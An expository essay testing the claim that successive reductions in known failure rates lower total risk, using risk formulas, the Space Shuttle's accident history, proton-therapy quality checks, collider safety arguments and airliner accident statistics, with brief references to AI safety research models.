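# Does reducing known risks lower total risk? The cumulativeness thesis tested against engineered and scientific systems

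## What it means for risk reductions to add up

Safety engineers try to prevent accidents and limit the resulting harm. Much of their daily work consists of finding a way in which a machine, a plant or a procedure can fail, making that failure rarer, and going on to the next one. The cumulativeness thesis is the claim that successive reductions in identified failure rates add up to a lower total risk. An identified failure rate is how often a known kind of failure happens per unit of use, such as a flight or a year of operation. Total risk is the expected harm from all failures together, including the ones nobody has thought of. People in many fields assume the thesis is true, usually without stating it.

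The records of spacecraft, airliners, nuclear reactors, power grids, cars, software and high-containment laboratories give mixed evidence for the claim that reducing known risks lowers total risk. Developers of AI models rely on the same claim whenever they train away failures their tests have found.

People who rely on the thesis may have any of three claims in mind:

1. All else equal, making one kind of failure rarer lowers the total.
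2. In practice, one reduction after another accumulates, so that a system with a long history of repairs is safer than it used to be.
3. Enough reductions make a system acceptably safe.

The all-else-equal claim is nearly a truth of arithmetic. The claim about practice is empirical and may be false for a particular system. The claim about acceptable safety requires still more, because total risk can fall for decades and still be too high. Safety engineers usually need this last claim. The textbook chapter *Safety* describes the field's aim as demonstrating that a system's overall risk is acceptably low, since almost no system can rule out accidents.

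### Risk as a sum

Whether risks can add up depends on what "risk" means. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson, 2005) distinguishes four common senses: an unwanted event that may or may not occur (lung cancer), its cause (smoking), its probability (a 10% chance of lung cancer), and its expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Expected harm is the sense that gives one figure for a whole system, because expected values add. In Hansson's example, an operation carries a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of a different accident that kills one, so the expected toll is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1, or 0.07 deaths.

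Professional risk analysts build on the same idea. In 1981 Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood, and its consequences. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes the method as computing the probability and consequences of failure scenarios. A probabilistic risk assessment is one such calculation. It derives the frequency of accidents from listed chains of failures and their estimated probabilities.

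For a whole system the sum looks like this:

H = E × (r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + … + rₙsₙ + rᵤsᵤ)

H is the expected harm over a period such as a year. E is exposure, meaning how much people use the system or how many copies of it exist. Each r is the rate of one known kind of failure per unit of use, and the s beside it is the average harm when that failure happens. The last term, rᵤsᵤ, is unlisted risk, which comes from kinds of failure that nobody has yet written down or that somebody has wrongly dismissed.

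The all-else-equal claim follows. If one r falls and nothing else changes, H falls by the reduction in r times its s times E. The failures need not be independent, because averages add whether or not the events are linked.

The severity of failures matters as much as their rate, and a count of failures leaves it out. Suppose a craft has three known kinds of failure, which occur 4, 3 and 2 times per 1,000 flights, and unlisted kinds that together occur 6 times. Each failure of the rarest known kind does a hundred times as much damage as a failure of any other kind. Halving the rates of the two more common known kinds removes 3.5 of the 15 failures, or 23%, but reduces expected harm by less than 2%.

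Expected harm is a contestable measure. As Hansson points out, it treats a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die as equal to a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die, and there are moral reasons to take one of these more seriously than the other. It is also hard to estimate when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events account for most of the total harm. An operator can then keep good records for years without seeing one of those events.

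The unlisted term is the harder problem because nobody can measure it directly. Hansson writes that there is no method for identifying every chain of events that could lead to a major accident in a complex system, so a list of failures cannot give the total risk. Practitioners concede this. Garrick, who helped build the field of quantitative risk analysis, named incompleteness as the foremost criticism of it. SATW, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, counts wrongly assessed and unrecognised risks as part of the "residual risk" that remains after every planned safety measure is in place.

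The risk from a mistaken assessment can be much larger than the calculated risk. Hansson imagines experts who put the chance that a therapeutic microbe turns virulent at 1 in 100 million, and he remarks that the decision-maker may really need to know how certain that conclusion is. To use invented numbers, if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the experts have made a mistake, and the true probability in that case is 1 in 100, the possible mistake contributes 1 in a million to the total risk, a hundred times the official estimate. Further work that cut the official estimate tenfold would barely change the total.

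### Why rare failures nearly add

Analysts often want the chance that at least one thing goes wrong on a given flight. Probabilities of this sort do not add exactly. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting through without any of them is the product of the chances of avoiding each, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For two failures, this equals p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The product p₁p₂ is the share of flights on which both failures occur, which a plain sum counts twice. This overlap is tiny when the probabilities are small. For the craft above, the plain sum is 15 per 1,000 and the exact figure is 14.92.

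Adding the probabilities doesn't work when failures are common. If every probability were a hundred times higher, at 40%, 30%, 20% and 60%, the sum would be a meaningless 150%, while the true chance of at least one failure would be about 87%. Halving the three known probabilities would lower that chance only to about 76%, since a flight that avoids one failure will often have another. The share of trouble-free flights therefore poorly reflects repairs to a very unreliable machine, even though each repair removes failures.

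Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail at once. The probability of harm is the product of the layers' failure probabilities, but only if they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that a single AI safety technique with a 1% chance of failure leaves a 1% chance of disaster, and that stacking such techniques can reduce this to 1 in 10 billion. The calculation is wrong if one event can disable several layers, which is called a common-cause failure. In an example of Hansson's, bad maintenance ruins both safety valves.

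### A worked example

The craft in the earlier example has known failure rates of 4, 3 and 2 per 1,000 flights and an unlisted failure rate of 6, for a total of 15. Assume now that every failure does the same harm. If engineers halve all three known rates, known failures fall from 9 to 4.5 per 1,000 flights and the total falls from 15 to 10.5. This is a 30% reduction, but anyone who counted only the listed failures would report 50%.

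| | Known failures per 1,000 flights | Unlisted failures per 1,000 flights | Total per 1,000 flights | Flights a year | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 | 6 | 15 | 1,000 | 15 |
| Known rates halved | 4.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 1,000 | 10.5 |
| Known rates halved again | 2.25 | 6 | 8.25 | 1,000 | 8.25 |
| Halved once, flights doubled | 4.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 2,000 | 21 |

A second halving lowers the total to 8.25, a further fall of 21%, and a third would lower it by about 14%. The reductions accumulate, but work on the listed risks cannot bring the total below 6. If passengers will accept at most 5 failures per 1,000 flights, no number of these reductions will make the craft acceptably safe, even though they do accumulate.

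Two kinds of work do lower the floor set by unlisted failures. The first is searching for those failures. Suppose investigators discover a third of them before repairing anything. The list grows from 9 to 11, which makes the craft look worse, but the total is still 15. Halving everything on the longer list then gives 5.5 + 4, or 9.5, compared with the 10.5 that the engineers reached without searching. The second is protection that works without knowing the cause. Hansson recommends installing sprinklers even where the estimated chance of fire is so low that they look uneconomical, because the estimates may omit some causes of fire. Such protection reduces both listed and unlisted harm, so a calculation that counts only listed harm undervalues it.

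In the last row of the table, the owners fly the craft twice as often because it is safer, and failures rise from 15 to 21 per year. Each passenger faces less risk per flight, but the public suffers more accidents. Which result matters depends on whether the question is about a single trip or society as a whole. About 43% more flying is enough to cancel the reduction in yearly failures from the repairs.

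### The conditions in the formula

The thesis holds in practice to the extent that the rest of the formula stays put while one rate falls. Each term can move.

Reducing one failure rate can raise others, since a repair may introduce a new fault or strain a neighbouring part. In the example, new failures at 4.5 per 1,000 flights would cancel the gain. People can also cancel it through behavioural adaptation, which means acting differently because a system has become safer. *Notes on risk compensation* describes how more dangerous use can offset some, all, or more than all of a safety improvement.

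Severity can rise too. If the known failures that remain after the halving do twice as much harm on average as known failures did before, the total is back at 15. This can happen without any single kind of accident becoming more harmful, when the repairs remove the mild cases of a failure and leave the severe ones.

Exposure can grow, as in the table. Growth in use is not always a net loss, because extra flights also bring benefits, and H measures only harm.

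The reduction also has to be real. A fleet that makes 1,000 flights a year and averages nine known failures will record five or fewer in more than one year in ten by chance, even if nobody has repaired anything. Staff may also start filing the same failures under another heading, or stop filing them. If the list of known failures shows a 50% drop but only half of that drop is real, the total in the example falls by 15%.

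None of this makes the thesis false, and the conditions do not have to hold exactly. A small rise in risk elsewhere only reduces the gain, and H goes up only when the increases outweigh the reduction. The dispute in any real case is therefore about the sizes of the reduction and the increases, which have to be estimated.

### Trading one risk for another

Graham and Wiener argue in *Risk vs. Risk* that a policy against one risk may introduce "countervailing risks" (also called offsetting risks), which are new or larger dangers that cancel some of the benefit. Airbags, for example, save adults in crashes but have killed children and small adults. Graham and Wiener propose a risk tradeoff analysis, in which the regulator weighs the reduction in the original risk against the countervailing risks before acting.

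The offsetting danger may fall on different people from those the measure protects. Whipple observes in *Redistributing Risk* (1985) that regulation can move risk from one technology or risk bearer to another. One example in the article is the pesticide EDB, whose leading alternatives had received less scrutiny and might have been no safer. In the formula, banning EDB would lower a listed rate and raise an unlisted one, so the recorded risk would fall whether or not total risk did.

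Whipple wrote in 1985 that no one knew how common such trades were, but that "many, if not most" safety measures worked without causing conspicuous shifts in risk. His judgment deserves weight against the more pessimistic anecdotes, although a survey of known cases would miss inconspicuous shifts.

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) holds that the downsides of a measure against one risk include whatever it adds to other risks, and that it makes little sense to plan the reduction of a single risk in isolation. Kaplan and Garrick had opened their paper with a similar remark, that people cannot avoid risk in life and can only choose between risks. For the cumulativeness thesis, this means that a sum of risk reductions is wrong unless it includes their side effects.

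### Reductions made one after another

Reductions in the risk of different failures add up, each weighted by that failure's share of the total risk. If two measures reduce the same failure, their effects multiply, because the second acts only on the risk left by the first. For example, halving the rate of a failure that occurs 4 times per 1,000 flights brings it to 2, and halving it again brings it to 1, a total reduction of 75%.

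Two mathematical models of AI development from late 2026 apply the multiplying rule to total risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the hazard of catastrophe at any later moment is multiplied by e⁻ˢ. Adding log 2 to S therefore halves every later hazard. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same equation and calculates that a year of safety research at the standard rate multiplies later hazard by about 0.36. A second such year would bring the factor to about 0.13, and further research could keep lowering it toward zero.

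This assumes a strong form of the cumulativeness thesis, because the factor shrinks unlisted dangers as much as listed ones. A factor of 0.36 would reduce the total by about 38% if it applied only to the known failures of the craft above, and by 64% if it applied to everything. Hazard in the models also depends on how capable the AI systems are and how fast they are advancing, so safety is not automatic. The baseline in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes that knowledge neither decays nor loses value against stronger systems, and a separate uncertainty exercise relaxes both assumptions.

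A medical assessment from the same year handles sequences more cautiously, because it allows for the possibility that a step in a safety measure can make things worse. Proton therapy treats tumours with a beam of protons, and before a patient's first session staff check that the machine will deliver the planned dose. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this. Staff can fire the beam into a detector and measure the dose, fire it without an external detector and reconstruct the dose from the machine's log files, or have independent software calculate the dose a second time.

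Experts at five proton centres scored 44 ways in which treatment could go wrong, spread over 20 steps of the work. They gave each failure marks from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how likely it is to escape notice, and the product of the three marks was its risk score. They first scored the work with no check at all. Then they scored each check at two stages: after the preparation it requires, which is mostly copying, altering and transferring treatment data, and again after the check was complete. Emert and colleagues combine the stages by multiplication:

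1 + total change = (1 + change from preparation) × (1 + change from the rest of the check)

Some steps in a safety check can increase risk. Preparing a measurement means making a modified copy of the treatment plan and moving it between computer systems, which creates new chances for error. For one failure, in which important treatment parameters are changed or set to unintended values, preparation raised the risk score by 46.7%. The measurement then roughly halved the raised score, leaving it about 26% below its starting value. Over the whole workflow, preparation multiplied the score by 1.045 and the rest of the check multiplied it by about 0.625, for a net factor of 0.653.

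| Check | Change after preparation | Change after the complete check | Change within the treatment steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | +4.5% | −34.7% | −41.7% |
| Log files | −2.9% | −40.3% | −50.3% |
| Second calculation | +1.6% | −8.5% | +7.0% |

The second calculation lowered some of the scores that make up the total and raised another. It cut the score for importing the patient's scans by 69.9% and did well wherever the risk came from the dose calculation. It caught nothing in the treatment steps, and the extra data handling it requires left the score there 7% higher than with no check at all. Log files did best overall but also slightly raised two scores, including the one for an unwanted object in the beam's path.

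These percentages measure expert judgement. The scores are ranks, so an 8 for severity is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and Emert and colleagues warn against reading the results as probabilities of harm to patients. They consider the direction and pattern of the changes more reliable than the exact values. They also assume that staff repeat the log-file analysis every day of treatment, which partly explains its lead over measurement. Without that repetition, they expect its benefit to approach that of measurement.

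The experts started from about 100 failures and kept those that a check seemed likely to affect, so the 40.3% fall applies only to the listed part of the risk, like the 50% in the flight example. They also dropped four failures that fewer than half of them had the experience to score. Two of these, the machine failing to write its log and the machine saving wrong data to it, are the failures most likely to undermine the check that ranked best. Emert and colleagues therefore advise against using log files as the main replacement for measurement unless a clinic validates and monitors the logs.

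They recommend a hybrid that assigns each check to the steps where it works best. But the experts scored each check separately, so we cannot tell from the scores how far the three reductions would add up in one clinic. Even for a single check, the experts would strictly have had to rescore the entire workflow after each added step, because each step changes the conditions for the others. For all three checks, that meant 17 more rounds of assessment, and the group judged that it lacked the resources for them.

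## The Space Shuttle: repaired failures and risks nobody had listed

The Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable crewed spacecraft, flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. Each launch used a winged orbiter that carried the crew, an external fuel tank coated in insulating foam, and two solid-fuel boosters. NASA lost two orbiters, each with seven people aboard: Challenger on the 25th mission, in January 1986, and Columbia on the 113th, in early 2003. Engineers changed the design after each accident and fixed many smaller faults during the program. NASA's safety analysts later estimated how much safer those repairs had made the Shuttle.

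### Risk reassessed flight by flight

By the end of the programme, NASA had a probabilistic risk assessment that covered equipment failures, leaks of explosive fluids, strikes by orbital debris, structural failures and human errors. Analysts had built this model after Columbia, using what they had learned from both accidents. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied it to milestone flights, starting with the first. For each flight, Hamlin adjusted the model to match the shuttle as it was at the time and calculated the chance of losing the vehicle and crew.

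That chance was 1 in 12 on the first flight and 1 in 90 on STS-133, one of the last, according to figures that *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) takes from Hamlin's paper. The risk fell in steps. Hamlin found little improvement over the first 25 flights, because nobody had yet dealt with the largest sources of risk. Engineers made many repairs in those years, but mostly to failures that contributed little to the total risk.

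Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report how much the main changes to the Shuttle altered the risk of losing the crew. The redesign after Challenger cut that risk by about 40%. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the tank, to comply with a government directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80%. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

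Together, these three steps multiply the risk by 0.6 × 1.8 × 0.65, or 0.70. They would have lowered it from roughly 1 in 10, when Challenger flew, to only about 1 in 14. Other changes must account for the rest of the fall to 1 in 90, although some of them may only have undone the harm from the new foam.

Some changes made the Shuttle more dangerous. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, excerpts a newspaper summary of NASA's study that puts the risk at 1 in 9 for the first nine flights, slightly worse than for the first flight alone. NASA disabled the ejection seats after the first four flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), a follow-up study of the increases, lists that decision among the causes, along with an engine upgrade that had unintended effects and changes that traded safety margin for performance.

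All these figures come from a model, and the early ones may be too high. If the risk of losing the shuttle had been 1 in 10 per flight, the 24 successes before Challenger would have had only about an 8% chance of happening. Two accidents are also too few to confirm the improvement. Even if the risk had never changed, there was about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them would fall within the first 25 flights.

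The flight software shows that repairing one part of a system well can do little to lower total risk. Orr reports that the risk of a catastrophic software error during ascent fell from 1 in 600 to 1 in 4,400, a sevenfold reduction. That accounts for about 2% of the overall reduction in risk. Although software had not caused the Challenger accident, the software team afterward audited the code for errors resembling those it already knew. It found several that had already flown and could have killed a crew. After flights resumed in 1988, nobody found another such error that had flown.

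### What people believed at the time

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. By Hamlin's later estimate, the engineers had understated the risk by a factor of about 10 and the managers by a factor of about 10,000.

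Better information was available from Louis Ullian, a range safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, which still implied about 1 in 25 for a craft with two boosters. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

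Formal assessments varied almost as widely:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | A contractor's engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | A second contractor, with more use of past data | 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house assessment, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | A similar NASA assessment, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | NASA's full assessments after Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

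NASA's own analysts produced their most favourable figure in 1998, at about the time the new foam was making launches more dangerous. The contractor who drew on past data in 1983 came within a factor of four of Hamlin's estimate, so John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager, was too generous when he later said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time".

Feynman allowed for failures that nobody had yet seen when he analyzed the main engines. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, and 13 of those failures came in the first half of that time, so the repairs seemed to be working. He still thought it reasonable to expect at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the risk from surprises alone was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Management's figure for all engine failures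 was 1 in 100,000.

### The seals and the foam

Rubber O-rings in the booster joints were meant to hold in hot gas. On flights before the Challenger accident, gas had eroded some rings or blown past them. Officials noted that the erosion was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because its design has already failed. On Challenger, gas escaped past a seal and the fuel tank ruptured.

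The repair made gas-sealing anomalies much rarer. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists them on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger and on only four of the 110 after it. This evidence does not depend on a risk model. But the redesign removed less than half the total risk, partly because the foam remained a danger.

Columbia was lost because a piece of foam broke off the tank during launch and made a hole in the leading edge of the left wing, which let in hot gas when the orbiter returned to the atmosphere. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that debris had damaged the Shuttle on every flight and that most missions had shed foam. The board knew of seven cases in which foam had come off the same part of the tank, including some that NASA had missed, according to the findings published by Spaceflight Now. After one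 earlier strike, managers asked engineers to explore a redesign but kept flying because they regarded foam damage as a maintenance problem. Columbia's last flight followed 87 successful Shuttle flights in a row.

Engineers knew before 1986 that O-rings could fail at low temperatures, and before 2003 that foam could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues call such risks "underappreciated". These risks still count as unlisted because managers had wrongly dismissed them.

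### A margin for what the list leaves out

NASA has long required reserves in its estimates of cost, schedule and mass, because projects tend to exceed them. It had no such requirement for its estimates of risk. Benjamin and colleagues asked how large a safety reserve should be.

For the Shuttle, they compared Hamlin's estimates with what a detailed assessment would have shown if the two accidents had never happened. To estimate the latter, they replaced the early risks of booster failure and debris strikes with the much lower values that analysts assigned after the repairs. On this comparison, the actual risk just before Challenger was about five times what an assessment would have calculated, and before the 87th flight it was still about three times the calculated risk.

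Other rockets provide firmer evidence because they failed often enough for their failure rates to be measured. Across 19 launch systems, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches up to 1999. For three rockets and the Shuttle, the chance of failure halved about every 40 flights in the early years, as engineers removed each cause of failure after it appeared. This is the accumulation the thesis describes, and engineers learned of many of the causes from the failures themselves.

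The gap between total and known risk varied widely across programmes. Benjamin and colleagues put the initial total at about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were developed in extreme haste. For the American Atlas, they put it at about three times. They found almost no gap for Delta, whose designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

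The evidence from other fields is less direct. Early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rates for some aircraft and electrical equipment, and up to six times for army helicopters, missiles and radar. Benjamin and colleagues attribute a factor of two to better technology and the rest to unlisted risks. Nuclear reactors had three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the rate that an American study had predicted. If that prediction had been correct, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents. The study also concerned American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

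The rocket figures have a weakness too. Most of the programmes had no probabilistic risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from later failure rates. Some early failures may have come from dangers that engineers knew about and accepted. Other analysts have also derived noticeably higher and lower initial failure rates from the same launches. The recommended margins are therefore rough:

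| Amount to add, as a multiple of the calculated risk | Conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | Shuttle and three rockets after 125 flights |
| About 1 | New system, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, familiar technology | Delta |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule as important as safety | Atlas |
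| About 4 | Significant time pressure, new technology, hierarchical management, with cost or schedule as important as safety | Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Molniya and Soyuz |

Benjamin and colleagues consider a margin of four typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. To keep such a system's total risk below 1 in 100, its designers would have to show a calculated risk below 1 in 500.

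The conditions in the table reflect the causes Benjamin and colleagues blame. Parts that share pipes, valves or controls can interact in ways designers never considered. Engineers may scale a design beyond their experience or use new technology in new surroundings. Managers may discourage bad news from below or supervise contractors poorly. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one organisation's software used metric units and another supplied data in imperial units. Benjamin and colleagues especially emphasise pressure to meet schedules and budgets, which the investigators of both Shuttle accidents also cited.

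Applying the zero margin for mature systems requires care, because a long record is a poor guide after a change to the design or to how a part is made. For example, the Freon-free foam raised the Shuttle's risk after about 90 flights.

Benjamin and colleagues express the margin as a multiple of known risk because they expect many repairs to reduce unlisted risk as well. After Columbia, for instance, NASA began photographing the shuttle's surface in orbit so that astronauts could repair serious damage before re-entry. The inspections were meant to catch damage from foam, but they also protected against micrometeoroid strikes. Benjamin and colleagues concede that a repair aimed at only one chain of events would not have this added benefit.

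### When the safety argument may be wrong

The Shuttle managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was only as good as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the problem a general form. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The second term covers the possibility that the argument is unsound. Suppose an outsider in 1985 had given the managers a 90% chance of being right, and had accepted the engineers' 1 in 100 if they were wrong. The outsider's estimate of the chance of losing a Shuttle would then have been 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the managers' figure.

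The effect is larger when the calculated risk is smaller. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. As with Hansson's therapeutic microbe, making the listed danger rarer would barely change the total, but an independent check that halved the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total.

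A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny given to the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The calculation may contain a mistake. The model may omit something important, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected a reaction involving lithium-7 and got 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Or the underlying theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

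Their main case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York started, a safety analysis estimated a risk below 2 in a billion per year of creating "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the planet into more of itself. The argument had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. The flaw had not hidden a large danger, but experts had missed it in a high-stakes argument.

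At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, most of the concern was about black holes. Physicists answered it with three arguments in sequence:

1. Any black holes should evaporate almost at once.
2. If they did not evaporate, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown charged ones to be harmless.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

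This is defence in depth applied to reasoning, and it works as long as no single mistake defeats all three arguments. Ord and colleagues praised the approach but did not think it settled the matter. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the probability that the argument was flawed and disaster followed, P(X|not A)P(not A), had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for a figure that low.

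They had no argument for a higher one either. A flawed proof of safety may still reach a true conclusion, and the formula doesn't help estimate how often that happens. It does show that a very small calculated risk is almost no guide to the total risk. One of the physicists behind the black-hole analysis spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each only one in a billion, their product would still be 10²² times the physicist's figure.

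Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, an unsound argument may overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but when the reported figure is close to zero, almost any correction raises it. They also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if the paper had a 90% chance of being wrong, the reported risk of one in a billion would still imply a risk of about one in 10 million.

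Shuttle engineers had an advantage over collider physicists because they could see warning signs short of disaster. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk estimate against smaller and more common failures, and the seal problems on 14 of 24 flights allowed such a check.

The repairs that followed did lower the total risk, though mostly by reducing risks that an early list would have missed or underrated. Just before Challenger, the total risk was about 1 in 10 per flight, but a detailed assessment would have found only about 1 in 50. By the end of the programme, the risk covered by such an assessment had roughly halved, while the total had fallen to 1 in 90. On these figures, about nine-tenths of the improvement came from reducing dangers whose importance the two accidents had revealed. The Shuttle was still far from safe, since another 25 flights at 1 in 90 would have carried about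 a one in four chance of losing another crew.

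## Airliners: decades of falling risk, and crashes caused by added protections

The Space Shuttle flew too rarely for anyone to measure its improvement directly. Airlines make as many flights every two minutes as the Shuttle made in 30 years, so the effect of their repairs is visible in their accident record, which is the strongest evidence for the cumulativeness thesis.

In 1959, at the start of the jet age, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures. By 1969 they had fewer than five, according to Boeing data cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT have calculated a passenger's chance of dying since then, counting deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, gives their results:

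| Period | Passenger boardings per death | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Risk per flight has fallen faster than the number of flights has grown. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the decade to 2015 with the decade to 2025. Departures rose by 22%, but the fatal accident rate fell by 60% and the number of fatal accidents fell by about half, to 31. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts propeller-driven airliners, and reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

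ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported in July 2026 that fatal accidents on scheduled flights fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, or from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, because the crash of Air India 171 killed 260 people. Boeing and Airbus leave that crash out of their statistics until investigators determine its cause.

Deaths vary enormously from year to year, and ICAO (2025) counted only 72 for 2023. ICAO's figures for 2024 and 2025 together come to about one death per 14 million passengers, close to Barnett and Reig Torra's figure for 2018–2022. The long fall in risk may have paused, but two years are too few to tell.

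### How the rate fell

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake a few weeks before, but only United's pilots had heard about it. Two years later NASA began running a confidential system where crews from any airline could report errors and close calls.

Similarly, when investigators find the cause of an accident, regulators can order every operator of that aircraft to make the repair. But IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the reports that an international treaty requires on accidents from 2019 to 2023. Africa had the lowest completion rate, at 19%, and the highest accident rate in 2025, at 7.86 per million flights compared with 1.32 worldwide. Weak regulators could explain both figures, so the comparison doesn't show how much investigation reduces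 accidents.

Manufacturers have also made particular kinds of accident rarer through design changes. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations. The third introduced electronic displays and terrain warnings, and its crews flew intact aircraft into the ground 87% less often than crews of the second. The fourth introduced fly-by-wire, in which computers relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and block those that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. Fatal losses of control were 91% less frequent than in the third generation. Over the ten years to 2025, the fourth generation had 0.04 fatal accidents of all kinds per million flights, compared with 0.14 for the third.

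Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Newer jets may also go to better-run airlines, which would explain some of the gap. But the direction of the gap is consistent with Paté-Cornell's *Managing Failure Risks* (2020), which uses fly-by-wire aircraft to rebut the idea that complexity necessarily makes a system more dangerous. These aircraft are both more complex and safer than the jets they replaced. She writes that backup systems usually add both complexity and safety, although common-cause failures can limit the benefit. This fits poorly with normal accident theory, which predicts serious accidents in complex, tightly connected systems.

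In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer asks how anyone could have known that jets would be so reliable. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By Boeing's count, the entire jet fleet has flown about two billion hours since 1959. At the 2025 rate of 78 million hours a year, a failure that just met the standard would occur about once every 13 years worldwide. No test programme can measure a rate that low, so engineers have to calculate it from assumptions that may be false.

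In 1988, for example, part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. Many small cracks in the fuselage had joined in a way that the designers' tests had not reproduced. Downer calls such accidents "rational" because they follow from beliefs that were reasonable but wrong.

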